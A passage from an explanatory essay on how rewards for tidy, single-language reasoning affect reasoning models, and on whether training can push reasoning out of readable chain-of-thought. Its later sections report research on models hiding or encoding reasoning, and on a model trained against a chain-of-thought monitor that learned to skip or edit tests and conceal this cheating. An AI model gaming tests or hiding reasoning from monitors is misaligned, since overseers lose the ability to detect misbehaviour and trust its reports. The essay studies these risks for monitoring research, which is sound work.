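A reward difference of a few hundredths can still have a large effect, because the method behind R1 scores each attempt relative to others at the same question. Suppose the model makes four attempts at an English question, in which 100%, 98%, 96% and 94% of the words are English. A right answer earns 1. The reward for correct layout is the same for all four, so it can be ignored. The table gives the totals and the resulting advantages for two cases, one where all four answers are right and one where the first and third are wrong.

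| Share of words in English | Total, all right | Advantage | Total, first and third wrong | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 2.00 | +1.34 | 1.00 | −0.96 |
| 98% | 1.98 | +0.45 | 1.98 | +1.04 |
| 96% | 1.96 | −0.45 | 0.96 | −1.04 |
| 94% | 1.94 | −1.34 | 1.94 | +0.96 |

When all four traces are correct, the mean reward is 1.97 and the standard deviation is about 0.022. Dividing by such a small number turns a difference of 0.03 into an advantage of 1.34. The update then depends only on form, and training makes a correct trace less likely because 6% of its words are foreign.

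When two answers are wrong, the standard deviation is about 0.49 and correctness matters most. The trace with the most foreign words now gets +0.96, while the one with the fewest gets −0.96. Language still matters slightly, but a four-point difference in it separates the two right answers (+1.04 and +0.96) by only 0.08, about 1/22 of the 1.79 gap that the same difference produced between two right answers in the first group.

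Groups with no variation in correctness become common as a model improves. If a model gets 95% of its attempts right on a set of questions, about 44% of groups of 16 will be entirely right (0.95 to the power of 16), or more if some questions are easier than others. Groups in which every attempt is wrong also have no variation in correctness. So the language reward has most influence on questions that the model always or never solves, and little on those where it is still learning which attempts work. This suits a developer fairly well if they want tidy text without disturbing the search for right answers, although nothing in the report indicates that DeepSeek planned it.

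In *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), the advantage is the reward minus the group's mean, no longer divided by the standard deviation. The all-right group above would then get advantages of +0.03, +0.01, −0.01 and −0.03, about 45 times smaller than before, while those in the mixed group would shrink only by about half. The recipe keeps the language reward for reasoning and agent tasks, but a four-point difference in language now changes the advantage by 0.04 regardless of which answers are correct. At the same weight, the language reward should therefore push much less on questions the model has already mastered.

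### DeepSeek's test of the cost

DeepSeek measured the effect of the language reward by training a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, with and without it. The supplement shows that language consistency decays over training without the reward and holds steady with it. The two runs perform comparably on AIME, but the run with the reward does slightly worse on LiveCodeBench.

DeepSeek published these results as curves without a table of values, so any numbers read off them are approximate. The consistency axis starts at about 0.86, so even without the reward the great majority of words stayed in the target language. The programming axis covers only about 12 percentage points, so the loss must be smaller than that, and DeepSeek calls it slight.

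The ablation also gives some evidence that text drifts by default. The 7B model's language drifted when nothing rewarded consistency, even though the model had learned from the same tidy examples as R1 before its RL began. The test covered only one small model, though, and didn't check whether words changed their meaning.

It is less clear how well the reward worked on R1 itself. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* counted switches between Chinese and English on 500 mathematics problems. Neither R1 nor R1-Zero switched on the English versions. On the Chinese versions, R1 switched in 27.1% of its traces and R1-Zero in only 10.9%, the opposite of what DeepSeek's account would suggest. The paper suggests that its own sampling method, which always took the most probable next token, may be the cause. R1-Zero switched less often but stayed in the other language for longer,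 so 0.82% of its tokens were foreign, compared with 0.38% for R1. R1 is therefore the more consistent model by the quantity that DeepSeek's reward measures.

Language mixing is easy to find outside Chinese and English. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* observed it in R1 for several languages, most strongly in French, and concluded that training it away is technically hard. However, all of R1's RL questions were in Chinese or English, so the language-consistency reward never acted on a French trace. DeepSeek warns that R1 may reason in English when a question is in a language other than those two.

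### Does a single language make a model reason worse?

DeepSeek's slight loss on programming is often cited as evidence that mixing languages helps models think. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* tests this idea most directly. It took QwQ-32B-Preview, a Chinese model that switched languages in 77.4% of its answers to Chinese problems, and blocked it from writing any English words. Accuracy on the Chinese versions of the 500 mathematics problems fell by 5.6 percentage points, a drop very unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.0017).

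Such a loss has plausible explanations. The English word "undefined" is a single token with one clear mathematical meaning, while the Chinese alternatives take two tokens each and are more ambiguous. The model also seems to have learned some technical terms better in English. The study also examined versions of a separate small model saved during RL and found that language mixing increased with training. Among attempts at the same question, those that mixed languages were right more often, so training reinforced them.

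But the same intervention helped on fill-in-the-blank questions from the Chinese college entrance exam, where the model reasoned better in Chinese but still tended to switch to English. The study also trained a small classifier to predict whether a switch would help or harm, and using it to guide the model raised accuracy by up to 2.92 points. If some switches help and others harm, the effect of banning them all will depend on the task.

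*Logic-RL* (2025), which trained models on logic puzzles, found that responses that mixed languages earned significantly lower rewards. This alone is weak evidence that mixing causes errors. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* found that models mix more on harder questions, so difficulty could cause both the mixing and the errors. The study of Chinese and English avoided this problem by comparing attempts at the same question.

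Blocking words probably also overstates how much training a model to use one language would hurt its performance. QwQ-32B-Preview hadn't been trained under the restriction, so when it was about to write "undefined", it had to continue in a way it had rarely used before. DeepSeek's 7B model had thousands of training steps to adapt, and its performance in mathematics didn't noticeably suffer. For Chinese and English, then, keeping to one language seems to reduce performance only slightly, and on some tasks it improves performance.

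### Other languages cost more

Making the trace match each user's language can lower accuracy for some languages. *Language Mixing in Reasoning Language Models* restricted which scripts three distilled versions of R1 could use while solving logic puzzles. On English, French and Chinese puzzles, restricting the models to the native script left accuracy about the same. On Arabic, Hindi and Japanese puzzles, the native script gave the worst results. Forcing the models into Latin script on Hindi puzzles raised accuracy by 44% to 115% relative to their unrestricted scores. The French result is weak evidence about reasoning in French, because French and English share a script and the restriction allowed both.

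Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Multilingual Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, controlled the language of the reasoning trace in two ways. They either asked for a language in the prompt or began the trace with a short sentence in that language, which the model then tends to keep using. The table gives accuracy on a multiple-choice test of general knowledge for two distilled versions of R1, with the share of the trace in the requested language in brackets.

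| Language | 7B model, asked | 7B model, trace begun for it | 70B model, asked | 70B model, trace begun for it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | 42% (96%) | 48% (96%) | 68% (9%) | 79% (78%) |
| Hindi | 31% (78%) | 29% (84%) | 65% (4%) | 75% (73%) |
| Korean | 38% (17%) | 23% (61%) | 74% (3%) | 74% (77%) |
| Swahili | 21% (7%) | 4% (76%) | 63% (6%) | 62% (90%) |
| Yoruba | 26% (16%) | 8% (97%) | 40% (9%) | 36% (94%) |

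Zhao and colleagues conclude that making a model reason in the user's language often reduces accuracy, especially in languages with little training data. For example, the small model scored 4% in Swahili and 8% in Yoruba. These scores are far worse than guessing, so it presumably often failed to give a usable answer.

The 70B model fits this conclusion much less well. When it was only asked to reason in the language of the question, it ignored the request in most languages and usually reasoned in English. When it was forced to, its accuracy rose in 9 of the 15 languages tested, fell in 4 and stayed the same in 2. Size may explain the difference, though the two models also come from different families. General knowledge is also a less demanding test than competition mathematics. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) draws the same distinction in its review of earlier work, which found that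 holding models to the user's language hurts performance on tasks that need heavy reasoning and helps on culturally grounded ones.

The language of the source material matters too. *Investigating the Role of Reasoning-Language Alignment in Monolingual Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) gave a Qwen3 model German questions and German documents to search. Reasoning in German helped here, perhaps because the model didn't have to translate the evidence as it went, but it didn't fully close the gap with English.

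Those experiments control language when the model is used. *Language as a Latent Variable for Reasoning Optimization* (2026) compared that approach with training. It first used RL to train a model to draw on several languages. Starting the trace with a word such as "D'accord" then made this model reason in the user's language much more often, with only a minor loss of accuracy. A second version, trained to reason in the language of the question, did so more consistently in most languages but was less accurate, especially in languages with little training data. So training doesn't always remove the loss of accuracy, although DeepSeek's result on mathematics might suggest that it does. *ExpLang* (2026) found that letting a model choose its reasoning language during RL produced larger gains than training it in English only, which is some evidence that this freedom is useful.

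Some of these comparisons may understate how much accuracy models lose when they reason in a language other than English. If a model slips back into English for part of its trace, its accuracy partly reflects its ability to reason in English. *ExpLang* therefore also reports a score that counts any trace in the wrong language as an error.

A developer whose staff and monitors read English can thus ask for English traces with little or no loss of accuracy, and perhaps a gain on some users' questions. A Yoruba speaker who wants to check the reasoning may be unable to read the trace that gives the best answer, and the model is less capable when it reasons in Yoruba.

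### Scores that a model can satisfy without becoming readable

How a developer measures language consistency matters a great deal. *Think Natively* (2025) introduced M-Thinker, a training method with a much stricter rule than DeepSeek's. A response gets 0 if the trace and the answer are entirely in the language of the question, and −1 otherwise. A second reward measures how well the reasoning agrees with an English trace.

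A drawback of the strict all-or-nothing rule is that it may not reward partial improvement. Cutting the foreign words from 20% to 10% raises the reward by 0.1 under DeepSeek's formula, but leaves it unchanged under the all-or-nothing rule unless the language detector no longer detects the words that remain. The model therefore gains most by getting past the detector, and the second reward still favours whatever reasoning comes closest to the English version.

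*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* (2026) reports that M-Thinker models' traces often contain Chinese and English words, but enough of the target language to satisfy a coarse detector. In *AdaMame* (2026), a 1.5-billion-parameter model used more than one language in 56.7% of its traces before this training, 70.2% after one round and 82.0% after two.

Both papers propose rival methods, so the researchers had some incentive to find faults. The rising figures also don't prove that the traces moved further from the user's language. A trace written wholly in English in reply to a Thai question contains no mixing, so a model that starts to use some Thai will mix more. Still, a reward meant to produce traces in one language evidently produced many in two or more. *AdaMame* also shows that a trace can get a perfect score for its main language while switching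 languages heavily, and proposes checking every line and word instead. DeepSeek's formula already works at the level of words, which makes it harder for a trace to score well this way.

### What other developers report

Mistral, like DeepSeek, saw language mixing before it added a language reward. In early experiments for *Magistral*, traces often combined English, Chinese and Russian words, in text that Mistral describes as coherent but undesirable for users. Mistral translated some training problems into a few other languages and added the 0.1 bonus for using one language throughout. It reports that the model then followed the user's language with very little switching, maintained its performance on reasoning tasks, and could reason in languages it had not practised.

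This result is more favourable than DeepSeek's, perhaps partly because the bonus is smaller. Mistral gives the bonus only to responses that a classifier judges to be in one language throughout, so it has the same potential weakness as M-Thinker's rule. But Mistral gives no second reward for matching English reasoning, which removes one incentive to cheat.

Other developers constrain language in different ways. Nemotron-Cascade was trained with a penalty for non-English tokens, and Mistral filtered the examples for Ministral 3. Some developers may add a constraint without announcing it. The released version of QwQ-32B switched languages on 29.2% of Chinese problems, down from 77.4% for the preview. *The Impact of Language Mixing on Bilingual LLM Reasoning* takes this drop as a hint that the developer had added such a constraint.

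*DeepSeek-V3.2* also describes a method that involves no grading. When the model writes its attempts during RL, it chooses only among the more probable next tokens, and DeepSeek applies the same restriction when it updates the model. DeepSeek did this to keep training stable, but found that it also preserved language consistency. A stray Chinese word in an English sentence is usually an improbable token, so the model seldom writes one, and training has fewer chances to reinforce it.

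## Does constraining the form change what the model learns?

DeepSeek's 7B model did about as well in mathematics with the language consistency reward as without it, but similar scores don't show that the two versions reasoned in the same way. A model rewarded for tidy text might express the same reasoning in tidier words. It might also reason internally and write tidy text that it doesn't need, which would be much worse for anyone who monitors the trace.

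### Three possibilities

Suppose a developer starts to reward plain English in the model that works out 17 × 24 in its own shorthand. This could have three effects. The first is restyling, where the model still computes 340 and 68 and adds them, but now writes this so that a person can follow it. The second is that the model loses steps it could do in shorthand but can't do in English, so it starts getting such problems wrong. The third is displacement, where the model works out the products internally and the English text plays no part in the answer.

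| | Accuracy | Trace length | Dependence on the trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restyling | Unchanged once the model has adapted | Changes only as much as the new wording requires | Unchanged |
| Lost steps | Falls, probably most on hard problems | Could go either way, since the model may spell steps out or drop them | Still high where the model succeeds |
| Displacement | Holds on problems the model can do internally, falls on others | Can shrink, or stay long as padding | Falls |

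Accuracy can reveal lost steps, but distinguishing restyling from displacement also requires testing whether the answer depends on the trace, for example by cutting or editing it. This test needs a comparison run with no form constraint, because Yu and colleagues found that dependence can fall under an outcome reward alone. DeepSeek's comparison covers language and accuracy but not dependence. It is good evidence that keeping to one language does not cause a large loss of steps, but it does not distinguish restyling from displacement.

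Sullivan and Koller suggest that their theorem, which links language drift to the reward a model can reach, may explain losses like the slight drop in DeepSeek's programming performance, which would then be a case of lost steps. But they concede that the theorem doesn't establish how much drift a model needs to perform well in practice, and that some tasks may require very little.

A fall in accuracy can also have a more mundane cause. In *Controllable Chains of Thought Can Reveal Less, Even Without Evasion Training*, Yong, Arnav and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 rewrite 15,000 mathematics traces in the voices of invented characters, such as "a deadpan rail scheduler who likes hamburgers". They told it to preserve the reasoning, so the rewrites changed little besides the form. They then fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b, a small open model from OpenAI, on the rewrites. The first fine-tuned version scored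 1.33% on AIME 2025, which seems to show that the model couldn't reason in character.

After a search over as many as 500 training configurations, the score rose to 43.33%, and the model followed instructions about its trace slightly better than the first version had. About 42 points of the initial loss therefore came from the training set-up, not the style. The rewrites were also often shorter than the originals, and keeping only those of similar length recovered some accuracy. The tuned model still did worse than the original model, and the remaining gap could reflect lost steps or tuning that was still imperfect. Researchers who report that a form constraint damages reasoning should first show that they tuned the constrained model as carefully as the unconstrained one.

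### Rewarding unreadable reasoning

If form and reasoning separate easily, a model should be able to keep its reasoning when a reward shifts its wording in any direction, including away from ordinary language. One researcher tested this on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small base model, by rewarding it for solving mathematics problems with reasoning that looked like neither mathematics nor English.

At each step the model made 16 attempts at each of 64 problems from a training set of 7,500. Training used the same kind of group scoring that DeepSeek used for R1. The longest runs lasted about 4,000 steps, or roughly 4 million attempts and a billion tokens. Another model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, served as the classifier, giving each trace an unreadability score, u, from 0 to 1. In the researcher's examples, ordinary algebra scored 0, similar working with most of its vowels removed scored 0.41, and random characters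 scored 1. The scale was smooth so that the model being trained could earn some reward for partial progress.

The researcher combined this score with correctness, c, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. For a response in the required layout, the basic reward was

R = 0.5 + u(1 + c)

A stricter version gave no reward unless u was above 0.5. A third version, R = c(0.5 + u), gave no reward for a wrong answer. The table lists the rewards at the two ends of the scale.

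| Trace | Answer | Basic reward | With threshold | Right answer required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable (u = 0) | Wrong | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Readable (u = 0) | Right | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Unreadable (u = 1) | Wrong | 1.5 | 1.5 | 0 |
| Unreadable (u = 1) | Right | 2.5 | 2.5 | 1.5 |

The basic reward gives nothing extra for a right answer if the trace is fully readable. With the version that requires a right answer, a model that already solves problems in plain English could triple its reward by making the same reasoning unreadable.

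No run produced traces that were both unreadable and useful. One run learned to get high unreadability scores from the first version of the classifier while the working that led to the answer stayed readable. The researcher then wrote a stricter classifier, which the model didn't learn to exploit even though training lasted ten times as long as it had needed to exploit the first one. This training produced text that was unreadable and useless. Accuracy rose slowly, probably because the model got better at answering without reasoning and partly memorised the problems. A model trained to answer without a trace had similar accuracy, and the small gap between the two didn't grow.

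The text in that run also barely changed from problem to problem, so it can't have contained much reasoning about them. When the reward required a correct answer, the model kept its reasoning readable and never learned to make it much less so. Even the longest unreadable runs were far less accurate than very short readable ones.

This model's useful reasoning disappeared when the reward pushed its text away from ordinary language, which suggests that steps were lost rather than restyled. The result also counts against displacement, because a model that could do the working internally would have kept its accuracy while writing gibberish.

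This is much weaker evidence about constraints that developers actually use. A reward for plain English pushes the model towards text like most of its training data, whereas this reward pushed it towards text it had hardly seen. RL can also reinforce only what the model happens to write. If a useful unreadable trace turned up once in a million attempts, the longest run would have contained about four. The researcher didn't search thoroughly for good training settings against the stricter classifier, and warned that a better starting point or much more computing power might change the outcome.

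Model size probably matters too, because a frontier model already knows ciphers, abbreviations and dozens of languages and so would start much closer to a workable private notation. *Preventing Language Models From Hiding Their Reasoning* (Roger and Greenblatt, 2023) showed that language models can be trained to gain accuracy from encoded steps that a reader doesn't understand. Qwen's difficulty may therefore have been in finding a code, and a larger model might find one. The experiment is decent evidence that small models don't discover useful private languages even when training rewards them for it, but it is little evidence about models a hundred times the size.

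### Can models change the form when asked?

CoT controllability is a model's ability to write its trace in whatever form the prompt asks for while still doing the task. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* introduced a set of more than 13,000 tests of this, called CoT-Control. Each test takes a problem from an existing benchmark, in areas such as science, programming and tool use, and adds one instruction about the trace. The instructions fall into three groups:

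- suppression, such as avoiding a word that the problem naturally calls for
- addition, such as ending every sentence with a given word
- style, such as writing only in lowercase.

The score is the share of traces that comply, regardless of accuracy, so a model can in principle score high without doing the task. Nishimura-Gasparian (2026), in a research note for METR that used the same tests, describes a trace that counted as a success because the model wrote "meow" between all its words, although it did no coherent reasoning. The scoring is also strict, so a trace entirely in lowercase except for one capital letter counted as a failure.

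The 13 models OpenAI tested scored between 0.1% and 15.4%. Nishimura-Gasparian notes that among OpenAI's own models, the score rose from 2.6% for GPT-5 to 6.0% for GPT-5.1 and 15.4% for GPT-5.2. Models often write in the trace that they are breaking the instruction and then keep breaking it, and they readily follow the same sorts of instructions in their final answers, so misunderstanding doesn't explain the low scores.

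Larger models in two open-weight families had somewhat more control over their reasoning traces, although the benefit of size tapered off. Control fell when models reasoned for longer, and it also fell during RL. The score of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo model dropped by more than a factor of ten during training on mathematics. Telling models that someone was monitoring their traces raised scores slightly. OpenAI also searched automatically for prompts that would increase control, but the gains transferred poorly to new kinds of instruction.

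These results suggest that form and reasoning are hard to separate. If the wording were independent of the reasoning, a model that can write a lowercase answer should also be able to write a lowercase trace. The fall during RL is also consistent with this, because an outcome reward reinforces the whole attempt, so the model learns how to solve problems together with a particular way of writing the solutions down. If so, a developer who changes the form also disturbs the reasoning, which makes lost steps more likely.

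The effect of length is less informative, because strict scoring would give longer traces lower scores even if the model's control over each sentence stayed the same. If a model has a 99% chance of complying in each sentence, and slips are independent, it complies throughout a 100-sentence trace 37% of the time and throughout a 500-sentence trace 0.7% of the time.

### Missing practice and fixed openings

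OpenAI says it doesn't yet understand why controllability is low. A mundane explanation is that models get plenty of practice following instructions about their answers but almost none following instructions about their traces.

Nishimura-Gasparian tested this by fine-tuning four open models, two from OpenAI and two from the Qwen family, on 240 examples each. To make an example, he had the model solve a problem with no instruction about the trace. He then had the trace edited to comply with an instruction, for example by translating it or changing it to capitals, and added that instruction to the prompt. Average compliance on CoT-Control, where most instructions differ from those in training, rose from 2.9% to 8.8%.

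The models probably had some of the skill already, since so little training is unlikely to teach a new one. In one case, the original 120-billion-parameter model wrote that it should reason in French but didn't, while the fine-tuned version did so. Fine-tuning had a mixed effect on accuracy but caused no general collapse, which would have suggested that reasoning steps were lost. But 8.8% is still low, and a lack of practice may be only part of the explanation.

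Van Deventer, Troitskii and Ruis (2026), in *The First Few Tokens Matter*, found that models fail to follow instructions about the form of their reasoning partly because of how traces begin. Qwen3-32B starts its reasoning with the word "Okay" with a probability of 99.89%, and an instruction about form lowers that only to 99.40%. A trace that should be in capitals, or should number each sentence, has therefore usually broken the instruction by its first word, and the model then continues the same way.

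One experiment blocked "Okay" and "Alright" as the first word and left the rest to the model. The table gives average compliance over eight kinds of instruction.

| | Instruction only | Usual openings blocked | Openings blocked, with an example in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 7.8% | 25.4% | 49.0% |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 2.9% | 22.5% | 37.4% |

If a model's reasoning depended on its usual wording, losing one word shouldn't improve its scores this much. The low scores seem to reflect a rigid habit at the start of the trace at least as much as any deep link between wording and reasoning. However, the scores measure compliance, and a model could comply while reasoning badly.

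The gains were mostly in style and addition. When Van Deventer and colleagues instead started the trace with a few words that already complied, the models became much better at many of those tasks, but barely better at leaving out a specified word. Across 12 models, those that were good at style and addition tended to be slightly worse at suppression. The sample is small, but the pattern makes sense, because banning a word that the problem calls for may remove the most natural way to state a step, while requiring capital letters leaves every step available. Most form constraints used in training resemble the style instructions, so averaging scores over all three groups probably makes these constraints look harder to satisfy than they are.

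Controllability also doesn't always fall during RL. Yong and colleagues cite a November 2026 OpenAI study in which it rose in Astra-class models, which include GPT-6 Astra. This shouldn't happen if RL inevitably tied reasoning to one way of writing it. The March study still shows that many models can't change the form of their traces on request, but it only weakly supports the idea that they would lose reasoning steps if training changed the form.

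### Does odd wording do any work?

A more direct test is to change the wording of a trace and see whether the answer changes. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2023) replaced the first part of a trace with a paraphrase, let the model continue from there, and checked whether it reached its original answer. If the exact wording carried hidden information, the paraphrase would destroy it, so paraphrasing more of the trace should not make the original answer more likely. On most tasks, however, the model returned to its original answer more often as the paraphrase covered more of the trace. The meaning was evidently enough, which favours the view that constraining the form changes only the style of the trace.

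Those models predate current reasoning models, and their traces were already in ordinary prose. Paraphrasing results are harder to interpret for traces like o3's. A paraphraser may replace "watchers", which means the grader, with something about guards, and the model could then fail because of the bad translation. A drop in accuracy would show that the word had a meaning to the model, but not that English couldn't express it.

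Roger and Greenblatt tested paraphrasing against encoding schemes designed to survive it. Under the right conditions, paraphrasing limited even their best schemes to 3 bits per kilobyte of text. That is enough to encode a choice among eight options in roughly 170 words, but far too little to encode the reasoning for a hard problem. So a model whose answers stay accurate after thorough paraphrasing is probably not relying on much encoded reasoning.

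*Do LLMs Encode Functional Importance of Reasoning Tokens?* (2026) pruned the traces of small Qwen and Llama models with a greedy method that removes the least useful tokens first. This method removed the supporting language well before the symbolic mathematics. Pruning the most predictable tokens first instead removed much of the mathematics early, because a token such as the result of a sum is easy to predict even though later steps need it. A form constraint that changes the connecting prose should therefore do little harm, but one that makes the model drop "obvious" intermediate results, as a length penalty might, could remove steps that it needs.

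For traces that are actually odd, the main evidence is still Jose's finding that accuracy fell when illegible passages were removed, but faulty hosting contaminated at least the R1 part of that work. In the discussion of *R1 CoT illegibility revisited*, Jose and nostalgebraist distinguish the claim that an illegible passage is worse than the readable reasoning the model could have written instead from the claim that it is no better than writing nothing.

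In the re-run, R1 made fewer errors when better hosting restored its readable traces, which supports the claim that readable reasoning would have been better. Nostalgebraist suspects that the gibberish was also no better than nothing, but calls this a hunch. Jose's removal test suggests that it was better than nothing. Jose had also sampled 100 attempts at each of 100 questions and found very little overall correlation between legibility and correctness, although the two were correlated, positively or negatively, on many individual questions.

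For a developer considering a form constraint, the most important comparison is between illegible and readable reasoning. If the model can do at least as well in plain language, then requiring plain language doesn't hurt performance, even if the odd passages were helping the model. Jose argues that illegible reasoning would be a concern even if it worked less well than readable reasoning, because a model might still be able to use text that nobody can monitor.

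### Can reasoning leave the text?

Displacement requires that a model can benefit from writing text whose meaning it doesn't use. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda, 2026) tested 13 frontier models on simple synthetic tasks, such as multiplying four-digit numbers. The models had to answer without writing out any reasoning, but the same filler, such as a list of animals or a run of numbers, was inserted before the answer to every question. The filler raised accuracy by up to 13 percentage points in some models, and it allowed Claude Opus 4.5 to satisfy a hidden arithmetic condition without losing accuracy on its main task.

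A tidy trace could in principle serve as filler in the same way while still looking normal. But filler helped only on some tasks, and much less than a real trace did. For Qwen3-235B, every type of filler helped with counting variables in code, but none helped with nested arithmetic. In one multiplication test, the gain persisted even when the filler positions had no access to the question, so hidden work on the problem can't explain it.

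Training didn't strengthen the effect either. RL made Qwen3-235B strongly favor particular filler, but neither RL nor SFT produced a benefit that lasted when Baherwani and colleagues tested the trained model. Qwen2.5-1.5B also failed to keep its accuracy while writing gibberish. Together, these results suggest that training doesn't easily move hard reasoning out of the text.

As models improve, they seem to do some of their reasoning without writing it in the trace. According to The Stack, GPT-6 Astra writes short or nearly empty traces more often than earlier models did, and this goes along with a greater ability to do tasks without writing out the reasoning. OpenAI has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text. A constraint on form is unlikely to be the cause of the shorter traces, since OpenAI says it is committed to not training its frontier models' traces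 directly.

For mild constraints such as keeping to English, restyling best explains the results so far, though a few steps may be lost on some tasks. Lost steps are a greater risk when a constraint pushes the model far from ordinary language or makes it leave things out. None of these experiments showed a form constraint causing displacement, where reasoning moves out of the text, but most weren't designed to detect it. DeepSeek could test for it with little extra work by cutting the traces of its two 7B models at matching points and comparing how often each model's answer is already fixed. If the answer is fixed much earlier in the model with the language reward, at the same accuracy, some of that model's reasoning has probably left the text.

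## Why do some developers decline to reward tidy reasoning?

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced its first reasoning model, o1, says that OpenAI could not train the model's reasoning trace to comply with its policies or suit users' preferences. If the trace is faithful and legible, OpenAI can read it for signs that the model is manipulating a user, for example, but this works only if the model is free to write its thoughts unaltered. OpenAI also didn't want to show users a trace it hadn't aligned, so it hid the raw trace and showed them a summary written by a model. It taught o1 to repeat useful ideas from the trace in its answers.

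OpenAI left the trace untrained so that it could monitor the model's reasoning. Monitoring is a less direct reason for hiding the trace: if only the developer reads it, it doesn't have to be presentable. OpenAI also cited user experience and competitive advantage, and competitors can train their own models on published traces. DeepSeek published R1's traces and tidied them mainly for users.

The rule was probably looser in practice than it sounds. According to the same announcement, building OpenAI's policies into the trace is an effective way to teach a model human values. That is hard to do without some pressure on what the trace contains.

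### The argument and its weakest premise

The argument against rewarding tidy traces starts from the claim that a reasoning model's traces are informative because training doesn't reward them for how they look. Training does reward a model's answers for looking helpful and harmless, and Korbak and colleagues point out that the same pressure acts on the working an ordinary chatbot writes when asked to think step by step. In a reasoning model, RL shapes the trace more like the model's internal activity, rewarding it only for leading to a good answer. The trace can therefore contain things that training penalises in answers, such as an intention to cheat.

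Baker, Huizinga and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, give another reason to expect models to state an intention to cheat in plain words. In human text, people who mention skipping some of the tests more often go on to skip them than to make an honest fix. A model trained on that text is more likely to cheat once it has written that it will. If the cheating is then rewarded, RL reinforces both the statement and the cheating.

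A sentence in a trace normally survives training if it helps with the answer or at least does no harm. If training also scores how the trace reads, a sentence can survive because the grader rates it highly. A trace can therefore come to look better while revealing less. When a sentence helps the model but lowers the grader's score, the model gets the most reward by finding the same benefit without writing it. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), turned this into the rule that developers should train only on outputs, never on whatever they use to inspect how the model reached them.

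Korbak and colleagues distinguish tasks that are too hard for a model to do without written reasoning from tasks where it merely tends to write its reasoning out. Training with a grader can easily remove reasoning that the model doesn't need to write, but reasoning it can't do internally is much harder to remove. Even then, the part a monitor would flag may not be the part the model needs to write.

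The premise about why traces are informative is the weakest. *Faithfulness as Information Flow* (2026) reports that small models trained only on outcomes learned shortcuts without mentioning them. A 1-billion-parameter Gemma model answered arithmetic questions that came with a guess attributed to a professor, which was right 75% of the time. The model increasingly followed wrong guesses as training went on, but seldom mentioned them in its traces. Larger Gemma models had to repair faulty code and were rewarded for passing the tests they could see. They often wrote out a table of the expected results instead of fixing the code, and almost never mentioned this in their traces.

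In *Monitorability as a Free Gift*, Xiong, Chen and Lakkaraju (2026) found that traces sometimes become more monitorable early in training even when nobody rewards them for looking good. This depends heavily on the training data, and diverse data and examples of following instructions help. Models that reasoned better were not necessarily more transparent. The gains in monitorability came mainly from less varied responses and more attention to the prompt, not from answers that depended more on the trace.

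Putting no training pressure on the trace removes one incentive for misleading text, but doesn't create an incentive for informative text. The arithmetic and coding shortcuts also needed little or no working, so the model would have written them down only if it tended to. The premise probably holds better on tasks that need long reasoning.

### Training against a monitor

The best-known evidence for the rest of the argument comes from Baker and colleagues at OpenAI. They first monitored a frontier model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini during training. The model was given code repositories and had to make all the tests pass. It learned two ways to cheat that worked almost everywhere: leaving the environment before all the tests had run, and skipping tests.

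The monitor was GPT-4o, a much weaker programmer than the model it monitored, prompted to look for this kind of behaviour. It caught 95% of these two cheats when it saw the trace as well as the model's actions, and 60% when it saw only the actions. Precision (the share of flagged attempts that really were cheating) was only slightly lower with the trace, at 77% compared with 81%. The monitor found one of the cheats before OpenAI's researchers did, and the other at about the same time.

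In a second experiment, Baker and colleagues tested what happens when the monitor becomes part of the reward. They trained a less advanced model on similar tasks, this time making it possible for the model to edit the tests, although the prompt told it not to. They counted an attempt as cheating if it passed the tests as the model had left them but failed the original tests. When the reward depended only on passing tests, cheating rose steadily, and halfway through training GPT-4o could detect nearly all of it from the trace.

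They then trained another copy and rewarded it only if it passed the tests and the monitor found nothing suspicious in the trace. The effect depended on how long training continued.

- After light training, the copy produced more genuine solutions than the ordinary model and cheated no more often.
- After heavy training, it still cheated less than the ordinary model, but at a significant rate, and the monitor caught almost none of it.

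This can mislead the developer about how much the model cheats. In an invented example, 60 of 100 attempts involve cheating before the monitor's verdict counts toward the reward, and the monitor flags 57 of them. After long training against the monitor, 30 of 100 involve cheating and it flags 1. Flagged cheating has fallen by 98%, but actual cheating has only halved. Baker and colleagues could measure actual cheating because they had built tasks where a program could check for it. A developer usually has no such check, so can't tell when to stop training.

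They also used the monitor to filter the output of finished models. The model made up to 32 attempts, stopping when one passed the monitor. From about a quarter of the way through training, the copy trained against the monitor got cheating solutions past this filter much more often, while the ordinary model's rate stayed low. By the middle of training, however, the ordinary model often failed to produce anything acceptable in 32 attempts. For most purposes, that failure is much better than undetected cheating, because the developer can see it.

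The monitor in these training experiments had access only to the trace. Baker and colleagues note that cheats this simple would be easier to catch if the monitor also had access to the actions, and that more complex cheats might be hard to carry out without reasoning about them openly. The study therefore shows that a model can learn to satisfy a monitor while still cheating, but it provides much less evidence about how easily this happens when the misbehaviour takes planning.

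They concluded that developers may have to accept a "monitorability tax", in the form of slightly weaker models or more expensive reasoning, to keep traces useful. OpenAI's *Detecting misbehavior in frontier reasoning models* (2025), a shorter account of the same work, recommends against strong pressure on the traces of frontier models and advises "extreme caution" even with light pressure. It suggests having a separate model summarise or clean the trace if users need to see a version that complies with company policy.

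### Does the result apply to form?

Baker and colleagues penalised what the trace revealed, not how it was written. The table compares how that penalty and a language reward of weight 0.1 would apply to four invented attempts, all of which pass the tests. In these examples, the monitor can read Chinese.

| Attempt | Tests only | Tests plus language reward | Tests plus monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cheats and says so, in English | 1 | 1.1 | 0 |
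| Cheats and says so, half in Chinese | 1 | 1.05 | 0 |
| Cheats without saying so, in English | 1 | 1.1 | 1 |
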